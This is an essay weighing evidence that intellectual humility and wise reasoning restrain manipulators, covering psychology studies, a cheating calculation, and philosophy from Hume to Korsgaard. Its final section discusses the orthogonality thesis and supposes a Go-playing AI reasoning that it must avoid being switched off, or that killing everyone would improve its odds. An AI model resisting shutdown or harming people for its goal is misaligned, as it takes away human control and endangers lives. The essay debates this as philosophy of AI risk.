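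*Humility is a double-edged sword for some leaders* (Roddel, 2019) describes University of Notre Dame research in which people saw leaders who displayed humility as less competent, independent and influential. Someone who wants to dominate a company might therefore do better by hiding his doubts, but someone who wants a stranger to relax might not mind seeming less important.

### Can people tell when humility is insincere?

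Insincere humility works only if people believe it. Swain, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between trust and humility*, reviewed 56 works and concluded that humility generally increases trust, though the results are inconsistent. They also cite evidence that people's ratings of their own humility correlate only weakly with other people's ratings of them. This could mean either that observers miss private doubts or that people flatter themselves.

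In one study in the review, how much people trusted a partner apparently depended on how intellectually humble the partner seemed to them. If so, convincingly faked humility should win about as much trust as sincere humility, at least until it stops convincing people. Another study found that subordinates trusted leaders less when the leaders overestimated their own humility. These leaders may have believed their own ratings, so they weren't necessarily pretending.

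Swain and colleagues note that followers may see their leader as a hypocrite if they take the leader's humility for an attempt to make a good impression. *Seeing is not believing* tested this idea in two studies. Measurement problems made the first, a survey, inconclusive. In the second, participants responded to a written scenario, and the results didn't support the prediction that perceived hypocrisy explains how people react to a leader's humility. But a scenario gives people few of the clues they would have at work, such as whether the boss ever takes the advice he asks for.

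There is no good estimate of how often observers detect false humility. Researchers would need to know what leaders privately believe, which questionnaires can't reliably reveal. They could instead record leaders asking for criticism, have people watch the recordings and guess whether the criticism would change any decisions, and later check whether they were right. *Intellectual Humility in the Eyes of Others*, a review of how people judge humility in others, lists authenticity as a subject for future research.

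It is also unclear how well displaying humility works for people with dark traits. The tables in Swain and colleagues' review include many things that might affect trust in a leader, such as gender and time pressure, but not the leader's narcissism or Machiavellianism, the traits that would make a leader most like a con artist.

Even sincere humility can have bad effects on other people. Swain and colleagues list a study that linked leaders' humility to unethical behaviour by staff on the company's behalf, partly because the staff felt like insiders. For example, an employee who feels the boss values him may be more willing to hide a defect from a customer. Other research has found that staff who take a leader's humility as recognition of their own merits feel more entitled and break more rules at work.

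### Are people with dark traits less humble?

Several studies suggest that intellectual humility and bad motives tend not to go together. According to Bowes, most studies have found a small to moderate negative correlation between intellectual humility and narcissism. She also describes research by Krumrei-Mancuso in which intellectual humility correlated at -0.25 with valuing power, 0.24 with valuing benevolence (caring about the people around you) and 0.22 with valuing universalism (caring about everyone).

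These results favour the constraint claim, but the correlated traits share at most about 6% of their variance. If humility and the desire for power both follow a bell curve, a correlation of -0.25 means that about a third of the most power-hungry tenth of people are still humbler than average. The influence could also run the other way, since people who want power may find it harder to admit mistakes.

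Part of the link with narcissism is true by definition, because narcissism includes feeling superior. It may also depend on which aspect of humility researchers measure. Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, found four main dimensions:

- open-mindedness, including acknowledging that others know more
- intellectual modesty, or not caring much about one's reputation for intelligence
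- corrigibility, or staying calm when someone challenges one's knowledge
- engagement, or wanting to investigate unfamiliar ideas

Of the four dimensions, only modesty had a distinctive link to narcissism. A cold manipulator who doesn't care whether people think he is clever could score well on modesty, and he would find the other three dimensions useful.

In their first study, a survey of 442 students, the researchers also found a group of answers they called intellectual Machiavellianism, meaning manipulating others to get information. They left it out of the final scale because it seemed to be just one kind of Machiavellianism. This made sense for a humility scale, but the scale can't distinguish someone who asks honest questions from someone who tricks people into answering, since both may know they have something to learn.

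All these correlations are hard to interpret because they rely on self-report. Alfano and colleagues point out that people who call themselves humble probably aren't, and they tried to word their questions to avoid the problem. Arrogant people may overrate their humility, which would make the negative link with narcissism look weaker than it is. Someone who wants to look good may claim to be humble and deny wanting power, which would make the link between humility and good values look stronger than it is. Nobody knows how large either error is. Bowes notes that narcissism was the only personality disorder trait that earlier studies had compared with intellectual humility, so those studies provide little evidence about psychopathy.

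### Does humility require good motives?

Some philosophers would object that a swindler who knows his limits isn't humble. Baehr argues that intellectual virtues such as humility involve valuing truth and understanding for their own sake. Roberts and Wood also regard a love of knowledge as central to intellectual virtue. The swindler wants the truth about his victim only because it will make him money, so on these accounts he lacks the virtue of humility.

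Other definitions don't mention motives. Whitcomb, Battaly, Baehr and Howard-Snyder (2017) define intellectual humility as properly attending to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Alfano and colleagues explain that owning a limitation includes trying to overcome it or contain its bad effects. Krumrei-Mancuso's (2025) encyclopedia entry on *Intellectual Humility* similarly defines it as an awareness of one's limitations and "appropriate attentiveness" to them. A swindler who knows that he misreads older women, and brings in a partner who doesn't misread them, seems to meet these definitions.

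The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The 2017 account, which Baehr helped to write, distinguishes being humble from being virtuously humble, and requires the right motive only for the virtue. The swindler can then be humble without having the virtue. But this depends on what "proper" and "appropriate" attention to limitations means. If it means attending to them when it matters for getting things right, the swindler still qualifies as humble. If it means attending to them as a good person would, then humility itself requires a good motive.

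Requiring a love of truth wouldn't rule out every manipulator. A researcher who is passionately curious about how people respond to grief might deceive a bereaved family to find out. He values the truth for its own sake and would give up a favourite theory if the evidence went against it. He lacks concern for the family, but that concern is a moral motive, which a purely intellectual virtue doesn't require.

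Alfano and colleagues quote Roberts and Wood's definition of humility as "a striking or unusual unconcern for social importance". This definition raises a similar problem. Norfleet showed some of this unconcern when he let con men take him for a fool to catch criminals. A con man could put up with the same contempt to make money. Roberts and Wood might reply that the con man's unconcern is only a tactic, whereas a humble person truly doesn't care about status. But some con men may not care about status either, because they want only money.

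Requiring a good motive mostly affects whether we call a manipulator's humility a virtue. He can still doubt his first impressions, correct his mistakes, and do his victims just as much harm.

The requirement may still help predict the limits of a person's humility. Someone who values truth only when it is useful to him has no reason to look into things he would rather not know. Goffman's con men told themselves that their victims deserved it, and they had good reason not to question this. A person who loves truth for its own sake should find such an excuse harder to believe, and might doubt his goals as well as his plans.

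Researchers could test whether such people really question their excuses, but humility questionnaires mostly don't measure why people want to know whether they are wrong. People whose scores rise after a course may have learned to check their beliefs more carefully without coming to care more about truth or about anyone else. It would be a mistake to define humility as well motivated, measure it without measuring motives, and then conclude that people with high scores mean well.

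## Does wise reasoning lead people to better ends?

Psychologists who study wisdom have some of the best human evidence for the constraint claim. The skill they measure combines intellectual humility with considering other viewpoints, and people who report more of it also give more to charity, volunteer more and give blood more often. But many of these psychologists count good aims as part of wisdom, and under that definition wise people will have good aims whether or not the skill leads to them.

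### Why the common wisdom model has two parts

Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to agree on what they were studying. Drawing on a survey of scientists in the field, *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt et al., 2020) proposed the common wisdom model, which describes wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". The metacognition is perspectival metacognition, and the moral grounding consists of aspirations such as compassion and wanting to do good for a wider group.

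The model includes moral aspirations as a separate part, alongside perspectival metacognition. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, points out that the model keeps whatever most of the surveyed researchers agreed on, and most of them evidently think that a wise person is moral. That is a simpler explanation for the separate part than an admission that perspectival metacognition can also serve bad aims. It shows how experts use the word "wisdom", but not whether the skill improves anyone's aims. The researchers hadn't overlooked this problem, since one of them, Howard Nusbaum, discussed in On Wisdom's *Episode 29* whether "evil wisdom" is possible.

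Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, object that the model doesn't explain how its two parts, moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition, are related. If they are separate, some people should have plenty of one and little of the other. People with good aims but little metacognition would do harm while meaning well, and people with plenty of metacognition but weak moral aspirations would be Machiavellian manipulators. But some descriptions of the model imply that moral aspirations cause perspectival metacognition, and others imply that metacognition has to come first. A course in metacognition would be enough if metacognition produces good aims, but it could produce better manipulators if the two are separate.

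Lees and Young also discuss one of the model's examples. A man has to catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding, but he can get a ticket only by stealing it from a distracted, wealthy-looking stranger. An unwise person would apply the rule that stealing is wrong. A wiser one would also consider that missing the wedding might be disloyal. Lees and Young doubt that the man could realize this without theory of mind, because he has to imagine how his friend would see it. The example is also awkward because the friend's viewpoint gives him a reason to steal, which suggests that considering more viewpoints can give people excuses for doing wrong as well as reasons not to.

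Their solution is to make theory of mind part of perspectival metacognition, partly because judging whether an action is wrong usually involves thinking about whom it hurts. This may better describe how people make moral judgments, but it doesn't explain why they would act on them. A manipulator can judge correctly that his plan will hurt someone and still carry it out. Children with better theory of mind lie more as well as help more, so a model that includes it would still need moral aspirations.

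Glück objects instead that the model describes how people reason about a problem in a laboratory, which may be a poor guide to what they do at home. She writes that she could probably give a wise answer to someone else's problem, but that in some family conflicts she yells and slams doors, or would like to. She thinks the model leaves out empathy and the ability to regulate one's emotions. In a 2010 survey, 30 experts rated both as important to wisdom, at 8.3 and 8.0 out of 9. If she is right, the model omits the qualities that seem most likely to restrain people with dark traits.

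In their reply, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) clarified what they meant by morality and said more about how it relates to perspectival metacognition. Grossmann acknowledged in another article that the moral part was "underspecified". He has since measured perspectival metacognition separately and tested whether it is associated with helping others. A more recent review, *Navigating the unknown*, describes the skill as one people use to choose between strategies that their culture supplies, for example in its proverbs. On that description, people could use it to choose a strategy for almost any aim.

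### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (chapters 12 and 13). Cleverness is the ability to work out what will achieve a goal, and to do it. It deserves praise if the goal is good and is unscrupulousness if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but also a good character, which makes the goal right. A romance scammer who works out that a pizza will win a lonely woman's trust is clever. The woman's daughter is clever too if she works out how to warn her mother without humiliating her, and unlike the scammer, she could also be practically wise.

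This doesn't settle the constraint claim, because Aristotle makes good aims a condition of practical wisdom. By that standard, a swindler who learned everything a course in wisdom can teach about viewpoints and uncertainty would still be only clever. Perspectival metacognition alone looks more like cleverness than practical wisdom, though a person could also use it to question their goals.

In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) prefer a model based on Aristotle's. Like Glück, they think the common wisdom model neglects emotion, and they find its account of morality vague. They also argue that practical wisdom concerns ends as well as means. In their reading of Aristotle, people first pick up good habits from their upbringing without much thought. Reflection then gives them reasons for what they want, and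 this changes the desires themselves. For example, a boy might return lost wallets because his parents praise him for it. As an adult, he understands how losing a wallet affects someone, and he returns wallets for that reason even if nobody will know.

On this view, reasoning can improve a person's ends, but it starts from habits that are already fairly decent. A boy whose parents praised him for keeping the wallets would have fewer decent habits to start from. So this version of the constraint claim may apply mainly to people who already mean well, and most wisdom studies recruit such people.

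### Giving in a game with real money

Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, studied a public goods game, which sets a person's own gain against the group's. Four anonymous strangers each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put into a shared pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 80 cents. But a player gets back only half of each cent he puts in, so one who keeps his 40 cents while the others give everything ends up with a dollar. Earlier experiments had found that people give less when they take longer to decide, perhaps because they notice that they earn more by keeping their money.

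In the first experiment, 634 people recalled a difficult experience with a friend and rated how they had dealt with it. The 22 questions covered intellectual humility, other people's perspectives, how the situation might change, how an outsider would see it, and the search for a compromise. In the game, some people had to decide within 10 seconds, others had to wait at least 10 seconds, and the rest had no instructions about time.

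Among the people who had to wait, those with higher wisdom scores gave more. In the other two groups, wisdom scores made no reliable difference to how much people gave. Waiting seemed to make low scorers less generous and high scorers more generous. Neither change was quite reliable on its own, but the difference between the two changes was reliable.

Wise reasoners gave more when they had time to think, but not when they decided quickly, as they should have if they had kinder impulses. This suggests that something in their thinking kept them from talking themselves out of giving, which is roughly what the constraint claim predicts. But the experiment didn't change anyone's wisdom, and people who reason wisely about their friends may also differ in other ways that show up only when they have time to think.

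The next two experiments did try to change how people reasoned. In one, 547 people thought about their decision either in the first person or by using their own names in the third person. In the other, 464 people saw a banner on the survey that read either "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". People in the first-person and "here and now" groups gave less the longer they took to decide. In the third-person and "bird's-eye view" groups, giving did not reliably vary with the time people took.

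Lees and Young slightly overstate this research when they cite it as evidence that encouraging perspectival metacognition increases cooperation. The main finding is that cooperation didn't fall as people took longer to decide. People also mostly chose how long to take, and slow deciders may have been less willing to give from the start. When the researchers made some people wait in the third experiment, the delay had no direct effect on giving.

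In the second experiment, people who had used the third person were more likely to guess that the study was about things like generosity, common goals or morality. Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel take this to mean that these people saw the game differently. But some may have been generous because they thought the researchers wanted them to be, and generosity costs little when the stake is 40 cents.

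The effects ranged from 0.17 to 0.44 standard deviations. When two groups differ by 0.44 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower one about 62% of the time.

### Donations in nine countries

A much larger study, *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* (Andor, Grossmann and colleagues, 2024), covered 13,500 people in nine European countries. It asked participants how much of a possible €100 prize they would give to atmosfair, a charity funding small electricity grids in villages without power. One participant in a hundred would win, so promising the whole prize cost €1 on average.

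The researchers measured wise reasoning with two questionnaires, one about how people had handled a recent disagreement with a friend or relative, and the other about what they had been thinking while they decided about the donation. People who scored one standard deviation above average on the first questionnaire gave 0.078 standard deviations more, and those who did so on the second gave 0.128 more. Wise reasoners also reported more volunteering, blood donation and voting, and the results were broadly similar in all nine countries.

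Neither wise reasoning nor people's socioeconomic characteristics predicted donations well. Wise reasoning accounted for 0.6% of the otherwise unexplained variation on the first measure and 1.6% on the second. Gender, age, education and income together accounted for 1.0% and 1.3%. *Wisdom to give*, another account of the same study, is therefore roughly right to describe the link between wise reasoning and donations as equal to the combined effect of socioeconomic characteristics.

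In an experiment within the study, some participants imagined how electricity would change the lives of people in a village before deciding on a donation, while a control group considered what the grids were for. The exercise raised wisdom scores by about 0.07 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on donations. Andor and colleagues conclude that giving depends on a lasting tendency to reason wisely, and they doubt that brief prompts can increase it.

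But the experiment could show little about whether wise reasoning causes giving. Even if the whole link of 0.128 were causal, raising wisdom by 0.07 would raise donations by only 0.07 × 0.128, or about 0.009 standard deviations. The margin of error was several times larger. To test for an effect, researchers would need an exercise that changed people's reasoning much more.

*Wisdom to give* found that the link between wise reasoning and helping was strongest among people with more income and education, and among those who felt connected to strangers. Of the three claims, this is closest to the amplifier claim, because people who feel that strangers matter, and who have money to spare, seem to translate wise reasoning into more help. If the skill widened people's concern, we might expect the biggest difference among those who don't yet feel connected to strangers, since they have the most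 room to change. But the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and people with little money may be unable to give more however much they care.

### Creativity with and without wisdom

In "Can wisdom guide intelligence and creativity toward prosocial ends?", published in the journal *Intelligence*, Jingmin Zhang, Yuling Wang and Liuqing Tian studied whether wisdom makes people use their other abilities kindly. Dolan (2026) reported on the paper that March in *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass*.

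In the first study, 132 people described an occasion when they had thought creatively, and judges rated their stories. They also said how willing they would be to share a limited supply of oxygen with a stranger in a submarine. Among people who scored low on wise thinking, the more creative ones were less willing to share, but this was not true of high scorers. In the second study, 801 people filled in questionnaires. Creative people were more considerate in everyday situations, for example by letting someone else choose first, but only if they scored high on wisdom.

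The constraint claim predicts this pattern, in which wisdom determines what people use another ability for. But the wisdom questionnaire in the second study included fairness and benevolence. Creative people who are also benevolent would be more considerate, so this result is little evidence about the rest of wisdom. Participants in the first study also didn't actually have to give up any oxygen.

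Social intelligence, which includes reading body language and adapting to other people, is much closer than creativity to what a con artist uses. The researchers expected to find the same pattern for social intelligence, but they found no consistent evidence.

### Do the questionnaires already measure kindness?

Wisdom scores might predict helping because the questionnaires partly ask about wanting to help. People in the donation study rated how much they had "tried to adopt the perspective of other people benefiting from the project", and how much they had balanced their own financial interest against their desire to do good. Someone who kept all the money because he didn't care about the villages would score low on both. People also answered right after deciding, so those who gave generously may have described their thinking in a way that matched their decision.

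The questionnaire about disagreements is better, because it has nothing to do with the charity. But it asks whether people tried to accommodate everyone's viewpoint and looked for a compromise. Doing so is partly a sign of goodwill, though a manipulator may seek a compromise too.

The link between wise reasoning and giving isn't due only to questions that mention other people's interests. The two questions about intellectual humility asked whether people had double-checked their opinion and looked for alternative explanations. Taken alone, they were linked to donations at 0.056, compared with 0.068 for the two about compromise. All five aspects of wise reasoning also showed a similar pattern in the public goods game. But the same people tend to score high on every aspect, so the result for the humility questions may partly reflect the other aspects.

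Another possible problem is that people flatter themselves when rating their own wisdom. Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, found that people who deceived themselves or wanted to make a good impression gave themselves higher scores when asked about their wisdom in general. This didn't seem to happen when they were asked about a specific event, as in both giving studies. But the researchers also found that people were only modestly consistent from one situation to another, so someone who reasons wisely about a quarrel with his sister may not do so about a customer he could cheat.

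### Do wise people just have kinder personalities?

Wise reasoning and generosity might also have a common cause. An agreeable person may listen to both sides of an argument and give to charity because he likes people, and he might give just as much if he never considered another viewpoint. Andor and colleagues checked for several such causes by adding other traits to their analysis, including trust in people, feeling connected to others, planning for the long term, and collectivism, measured partly by how much people care about their coworkers. The table shows the results for the questionnaire about disagreements.

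| Behaviour | Link with wise reasoning | Link after adding the other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Donating in the experiment | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| Giving to charity in the past year | 0.112 | 0.068 |
| Giving blood | 0.096 | 0.061 |
| Following pandemic rules | 0.206 | 0.110 |
| Volunteering regularly | 0.169 | 0.107 |
| Belonging to an environmental group | 0.189 | 0.132 |
| Voting | 0.050 | 0.032 (not significant) |

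The links shrink by 30% to 47%, so shared traits probably explain part of them. The correction may be too large if wise reasoning makes people trust others or care about them. It may instead be too small, because the added traits don't include agreeableness or Honesty-Humility, the two that seem most likely to matter.

*Wisdom*, a dissertation on employees and students, does include both. It examined moral disengagement, or finding excuses for behaving badly, as Goffman's con men did. In samples of 136 students and 417 working adults, wisdom predicted moral disengagement even after accounting for agreeableness and Honesty-Humility, presumably with wiser people making fewer excuses. Among the working adults, moral disengagement helped explain the link between wisdom and misconduct at work.

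The dissertation also tested whether wisdom had a different effect on people who cared more about being moral. The amplifier claim suggests that it should, but neither sample supported this. Such differences are hard to detect, and the samples may have been too small. Wisdom and scruples may also both come from something nobody measured, such as upbringing.

### When does honesty pay?

Wise reasoning might make people cooperate simply because they see that cooperating is in their interest. Andor and colleagues acknowledge that people who see the bigger picture may realize that cooperating now encourages others to cooperate later. They also wouldn't necessarily expect wise people to give more in a context-free dictator game, where one person divides money with a stranger who has no say.

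A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far self-interest can go. Two business partners deal with each other repeatedly, and each time, each partner can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, perhaps because the partnership has a 10% chance of ending first.

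Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² and so on, which comes to 3 / (1 - 0.9) = 30 points. Mutual cheating is worth 10 by the same calculation.

Now suppose that one partner cheats secretly while the other goes on cooperating. She notices each cheat with probability q, and once she does, they both cheat for good. If V is the value of cheating until caught, then

V = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 - q) × V + q × 10], which gives V = (5 + 9q) / (0.1 + 0.9q).

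| Chance that she notices each cheat | Value of steady cooperation | Value of cheating until caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 14.0 |
| 20% | 30 | 24.3 |
| 11.1% | 30 | 30.0 |
| 5% | 30 | 37.6 |

A selfish man cooperates with his partner only if she would notice more than one in nine of his cheats. If he gets better at deceiving her, and the chance that she notices a cheat falls from 20% to 5%, he has less reason to cooperate and starts cheating, though his goals haven't changed.

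Thinking further ahead has the opposite effect. Suppose a short-sighted man counts a point in the next round as only half a point. He cheats, because cooperation is worth 6 points to him and cheating with a 20% chance of being noticed is worth about 8.7. If he learns to count a point in the next round as 0.9 of a point, he will cooperate. He still cares only about his own points, though a psychologist might well conclude that he had become a better person. If the same training also taught him what his partner overlooks, he might start cheating again, and for longer.

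Caring about the partner changes the calculation in a different way. If he values her points as much as his own, cooperation is worth 6 to him in every round and cheating is worth 5, so he cooperates even if she could never find out. In this game, valuing her points at just over two thirds of his own is enough.

This kind of self-interest can't easily explain everything in the giving studies. Participants played the public goods game once, with anonymous strangers, so a player who gave the full 40 cents lost 20 cents with no chance to recover it. The donations to atmosfair also brought nothing in return. Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel suggest, however, that someone who takes an observer's view may treat a single game as one of many similar situations. People may also bring habits to the game that benefit them in ordinary life, where others remember who was selfish.

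Some of the survey results fit self-interest better. The strongest link in the table is with following pandemic rules, which protected the people who followed them as well as others. The donation in the experiment, which offered no benefit except perhaps a good conscience, had one of the weakest links. But volunteering, which takes time and effort, had a link more than twice as strong as the donation's. Self-interest probably explains some of the connection, and a small part of it probably reflects what people care about, at least among people who mean fairly well.

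### An experiment that could separate ends from means

Researchers could find out more by training people to reason wisely and then giving them a chance to cheat in secret. They would screen a large group for exploitative traits and recruit the top-scoring 10%. Half would spend several weeks practising wise reasoning, for example by writing about their own conflicts in the third person. The other half would spend the same time on an unrelated task, such as reasoning about physical objects.

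Some weeks later, everyone would toss a coin and report the result. Reporting heads would take €5 from a stranger, and reporting tails would take nothing. Some people would toss the coin on video, knowing that the stranger would see the recording. Others would toss their own coin at home, where nobody could check.

The researchers couldn't tell which individuals had lied at home, but they could estimate how many. If 80% report heads when only 50% should have got it, the extra 30% come from the half who got tails, so about 60% of the people who got tails lied. The next table uses made-up numbers to show what each possibility would look like.

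| What the training changes | Lying when the stranger will see | Lying when nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 60% |
| Means only | 10% | 60% |
| Ends | 10% | 30% |

The last column matters most, because people who have only learned that honesty benefits them will still lie when nobody can check. The researchers could also let people on video pay €1 to keep the recording from the stranger. Someone who no longer wants to take the money has little reason to pay for secrecy, while someone who has only become more careful might think it worth €1.

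A coin toss doesn't require any social skill, so the experiment would also need a task in which people have to persuade someone. One possibility is a negotiation for real money in which they can lie about what they are selling. If trained people lied as often as before but their partners believed them more, that would support the amplifier claim.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in secret lying from 60% to 30%, researchers would need about 135 people in each group. To find 270 people in the most exploitative tenth, they would have to screen about 2,700, which a survey like Andor's could easily do. But the effects in this research have been small. If training reduced secret lying only from 60% to 50%, they would need about 1,100 people in each group and would have to screen about 22,000.

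## Can self-scrutiny give an agent reason to change its aims?

An experiment could show whether people who practise wise reasoning stop wanting to cheat. Philosophers have asked the related question of whether a cheat who examined his aims carefully enough would find a reason to give them up. If he would, the constraint claim would hold for anyone who reflects well and acts on the result, and swindlers would be people who haven't reflected enough.

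### Hume's sensible knave

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that people use reason to discover facts and to work out how to get what they want, but that their desires have to come from somewhere else. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he called reason "the slave of the passions". A man who wants to hurt his brother for betraying him may lose that desire when he learns that the betrayal never happened. Reasoning has then corrected a belief the desire depended on. If he has his facts right and still wants to hurt his brother, Hume could call him cruel but wouldn't say he was reasoning badly.

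In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (*Section IX. Conclusion*, Hume Texts Online), Hume describes a sensible knave who reasons well and cheats. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and that society couldn't survive if nobody respected property. So he generally keeps the rules, but breaks them when he can gain a lot without doing much damage to society. He resembles the selfish business partner who cheats only when he is unlikely to be noticed.

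Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would convince such a man, but he offers two considerations. Knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some tempting opportunity and lose their reputation. And even a knave who succeeds gives up his peace of mind for things that aren't worth much. A careful enough knave can avoid the first problem. The second will only trouble someone who minds being a cheat, and Hume concedes that a man who feels no reluctance about villainy has lost an important motive for virtue. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer.

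Critics of Hume's view dispute its premise that no belief can move a person to act without a desire already in place. They say that a woman may keep a promise simply because she sees that she ought to. Hume's defenders reply that she must have wanted to do what she ought to do. But if the only evidence for this desire is that she kept the promise, the desire doesn't explain much about why she kept it.

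### Korsgaard and Smith

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who builds on Kant, tries to show in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that the knave already has a commitment that rules out his cheating. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives him a reason to act. The knave wants a widow's money, and he can ask whether that is a reason to take it.
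2. To answer, he needs some idea of who he is that makes his life worth living, such as being a good provider for his family.
3. He can also ask why being a provider matters. It matters because he is a creature who can't act without some such idea of himself. So whenever he treats something as a reason, he is valuing his own humanity, meaning his capacity to choose his ends by reflection.
4. Reasons aren't private. If the widow asks how he would like it if someone did this to him, he hears a reason and not just a noise. So he has to value her humanity as well as his own.

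Critics mostly attack the last step. The knave may fully understand, through perspective-taking, that the widow has a reason to object to losing her savings. But he can recognize it as a reason for her without treating it as a reason for him, just as a chess player knows why his opponent wants to save her queen and takes it anyway. Allan Gibbard raised a more extreme case against Korsgaard, that of an agent who seems horrible rather than confused. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes him as a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize the suffering in the world.

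In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it. A fully rational person would know all the relevant facts, believe nothing false, and have adjusted their desires until they formed a coherent whole. Smith adds that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If so, the knave's fully rational self would want him to leave the widow alone, and the knave has a reason to do so whatever he wants now.

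The disputed premise here is that people who scrutinize their desires will come to agree. Smith points out that people who argue about morality often do, as they did about slavery. But those people may have shared some sympathy for others from the start. Two people who each make their desires coherent could still want very different things if their original desires were very different. A kind man who notices that he ignores suffering abroad may start to care about it. Caligula, noticing that his fondness for his horse conflicts with his cruelty, could become consistent by giving up the fondness.

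### Do psychopaths lack feeling or reason?

If people could reason well and remain indifferent to morality, that would count against Korsgaard and Smith. Zarpentine notes that philosophers often give psychopaths as examples of such rational amoralists. Wonderly points out in *Psychopathy, agency, and practical reason* that real psychopaths are seldom sadists who do evil for its own sake, so they are closer to the knave than to Caligula.

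Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths pose a problem for moral rationalism, the view that morality rests on reason. He relied on tests of whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. In a small study by James Blair, psychopathic offenders didn't make this distinction clearly. Nichols argued that poor perspective-taking couldn't explain this, because autistic children often find perspective-taking hard and still make the distinction. He attributed the failure to psychopaths' weak emotional response to other people's suffering.

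A 2012 study by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl cast doubt on the test result. The researchers told 109 offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral violations, and those with higher overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others. Perhaps psychopaths know which acts are wrong but don't care. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* discusses a similar distinction in criminal law, between knowing that the law or society prohibits an act and appreciating that it is wrong.

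In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett used autism to defend the opposite view. If a lack of empathy makes psychopaths amoral, it should make autistic people amoral too, since researchers often say that autistic people also lack empathy. But many autistic people care about others and have a strong sense of duty. Kennett concluded that a Kantian respect for reasons matters more to morality than empathy does.

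This argument fails to separate cognitive from affective empathy. Autistic people more often have difficulty with the cognitive kind, and many are upset by another person's distress once they know about it, whereas psychopathic people mainly lack the affective kind. So the comparison doesn't show that concern is unnecessary for morality, but it does suggest that someone can have decent aims without being good at perspective-taking, as the independence claim predicts. Nichols and Kennett disagree about what makes people moral, but neither thinks it is skill at perspective-taking.

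Other philosophers deny that psychopaths reason well. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their behaviour as well as anyone. A burglar who badly wants to stay out of prison but brags about a break-in is failing by his own standards. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence.

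In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) argues that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had damage to the front of the brain. Some did well on intelligence tests but had blunted emotions and made disastrous decisions about money and work. If Coates is right, a person who feels nothing about a future loss, his own or someone else's, can't reason about it properly, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is feeling or reason that psychopaths lack.

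The failing probably lies in both reasoning and feeling, though more in feeling. Psychopaths are therefore a poor test of the constraint claim, because many of them plan badly and so can't show what a careful reasoner without concern for others would do. The sensible knave would be a better test, but studies of prisoners are unlikely to include someone so patient and discreet.

### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

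Some philosophers have asked the same question about artificial agents, which needn't have human feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else. His examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

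Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. His orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view of reason, but Bostrom says it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a very intelligent agent might want something else more, or might never acquire those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people confuse the two and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. How often intelligent machines have bad goals depends on how people build them, which the thesis doesn't address.

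Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that warnings about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. But they argue that a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, can see that the point is to have fun, and let the child win. People who worry about AI suppose that a vastly improved program for the board game Go could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

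Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could consider this thought and reject it. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", the thought is false. If it means "prevents more suffering", the program can agree that killing people causes suffering and carry on, because it doesn't aim to prevent suffering. Häggström says such a thought would change the program's goal only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

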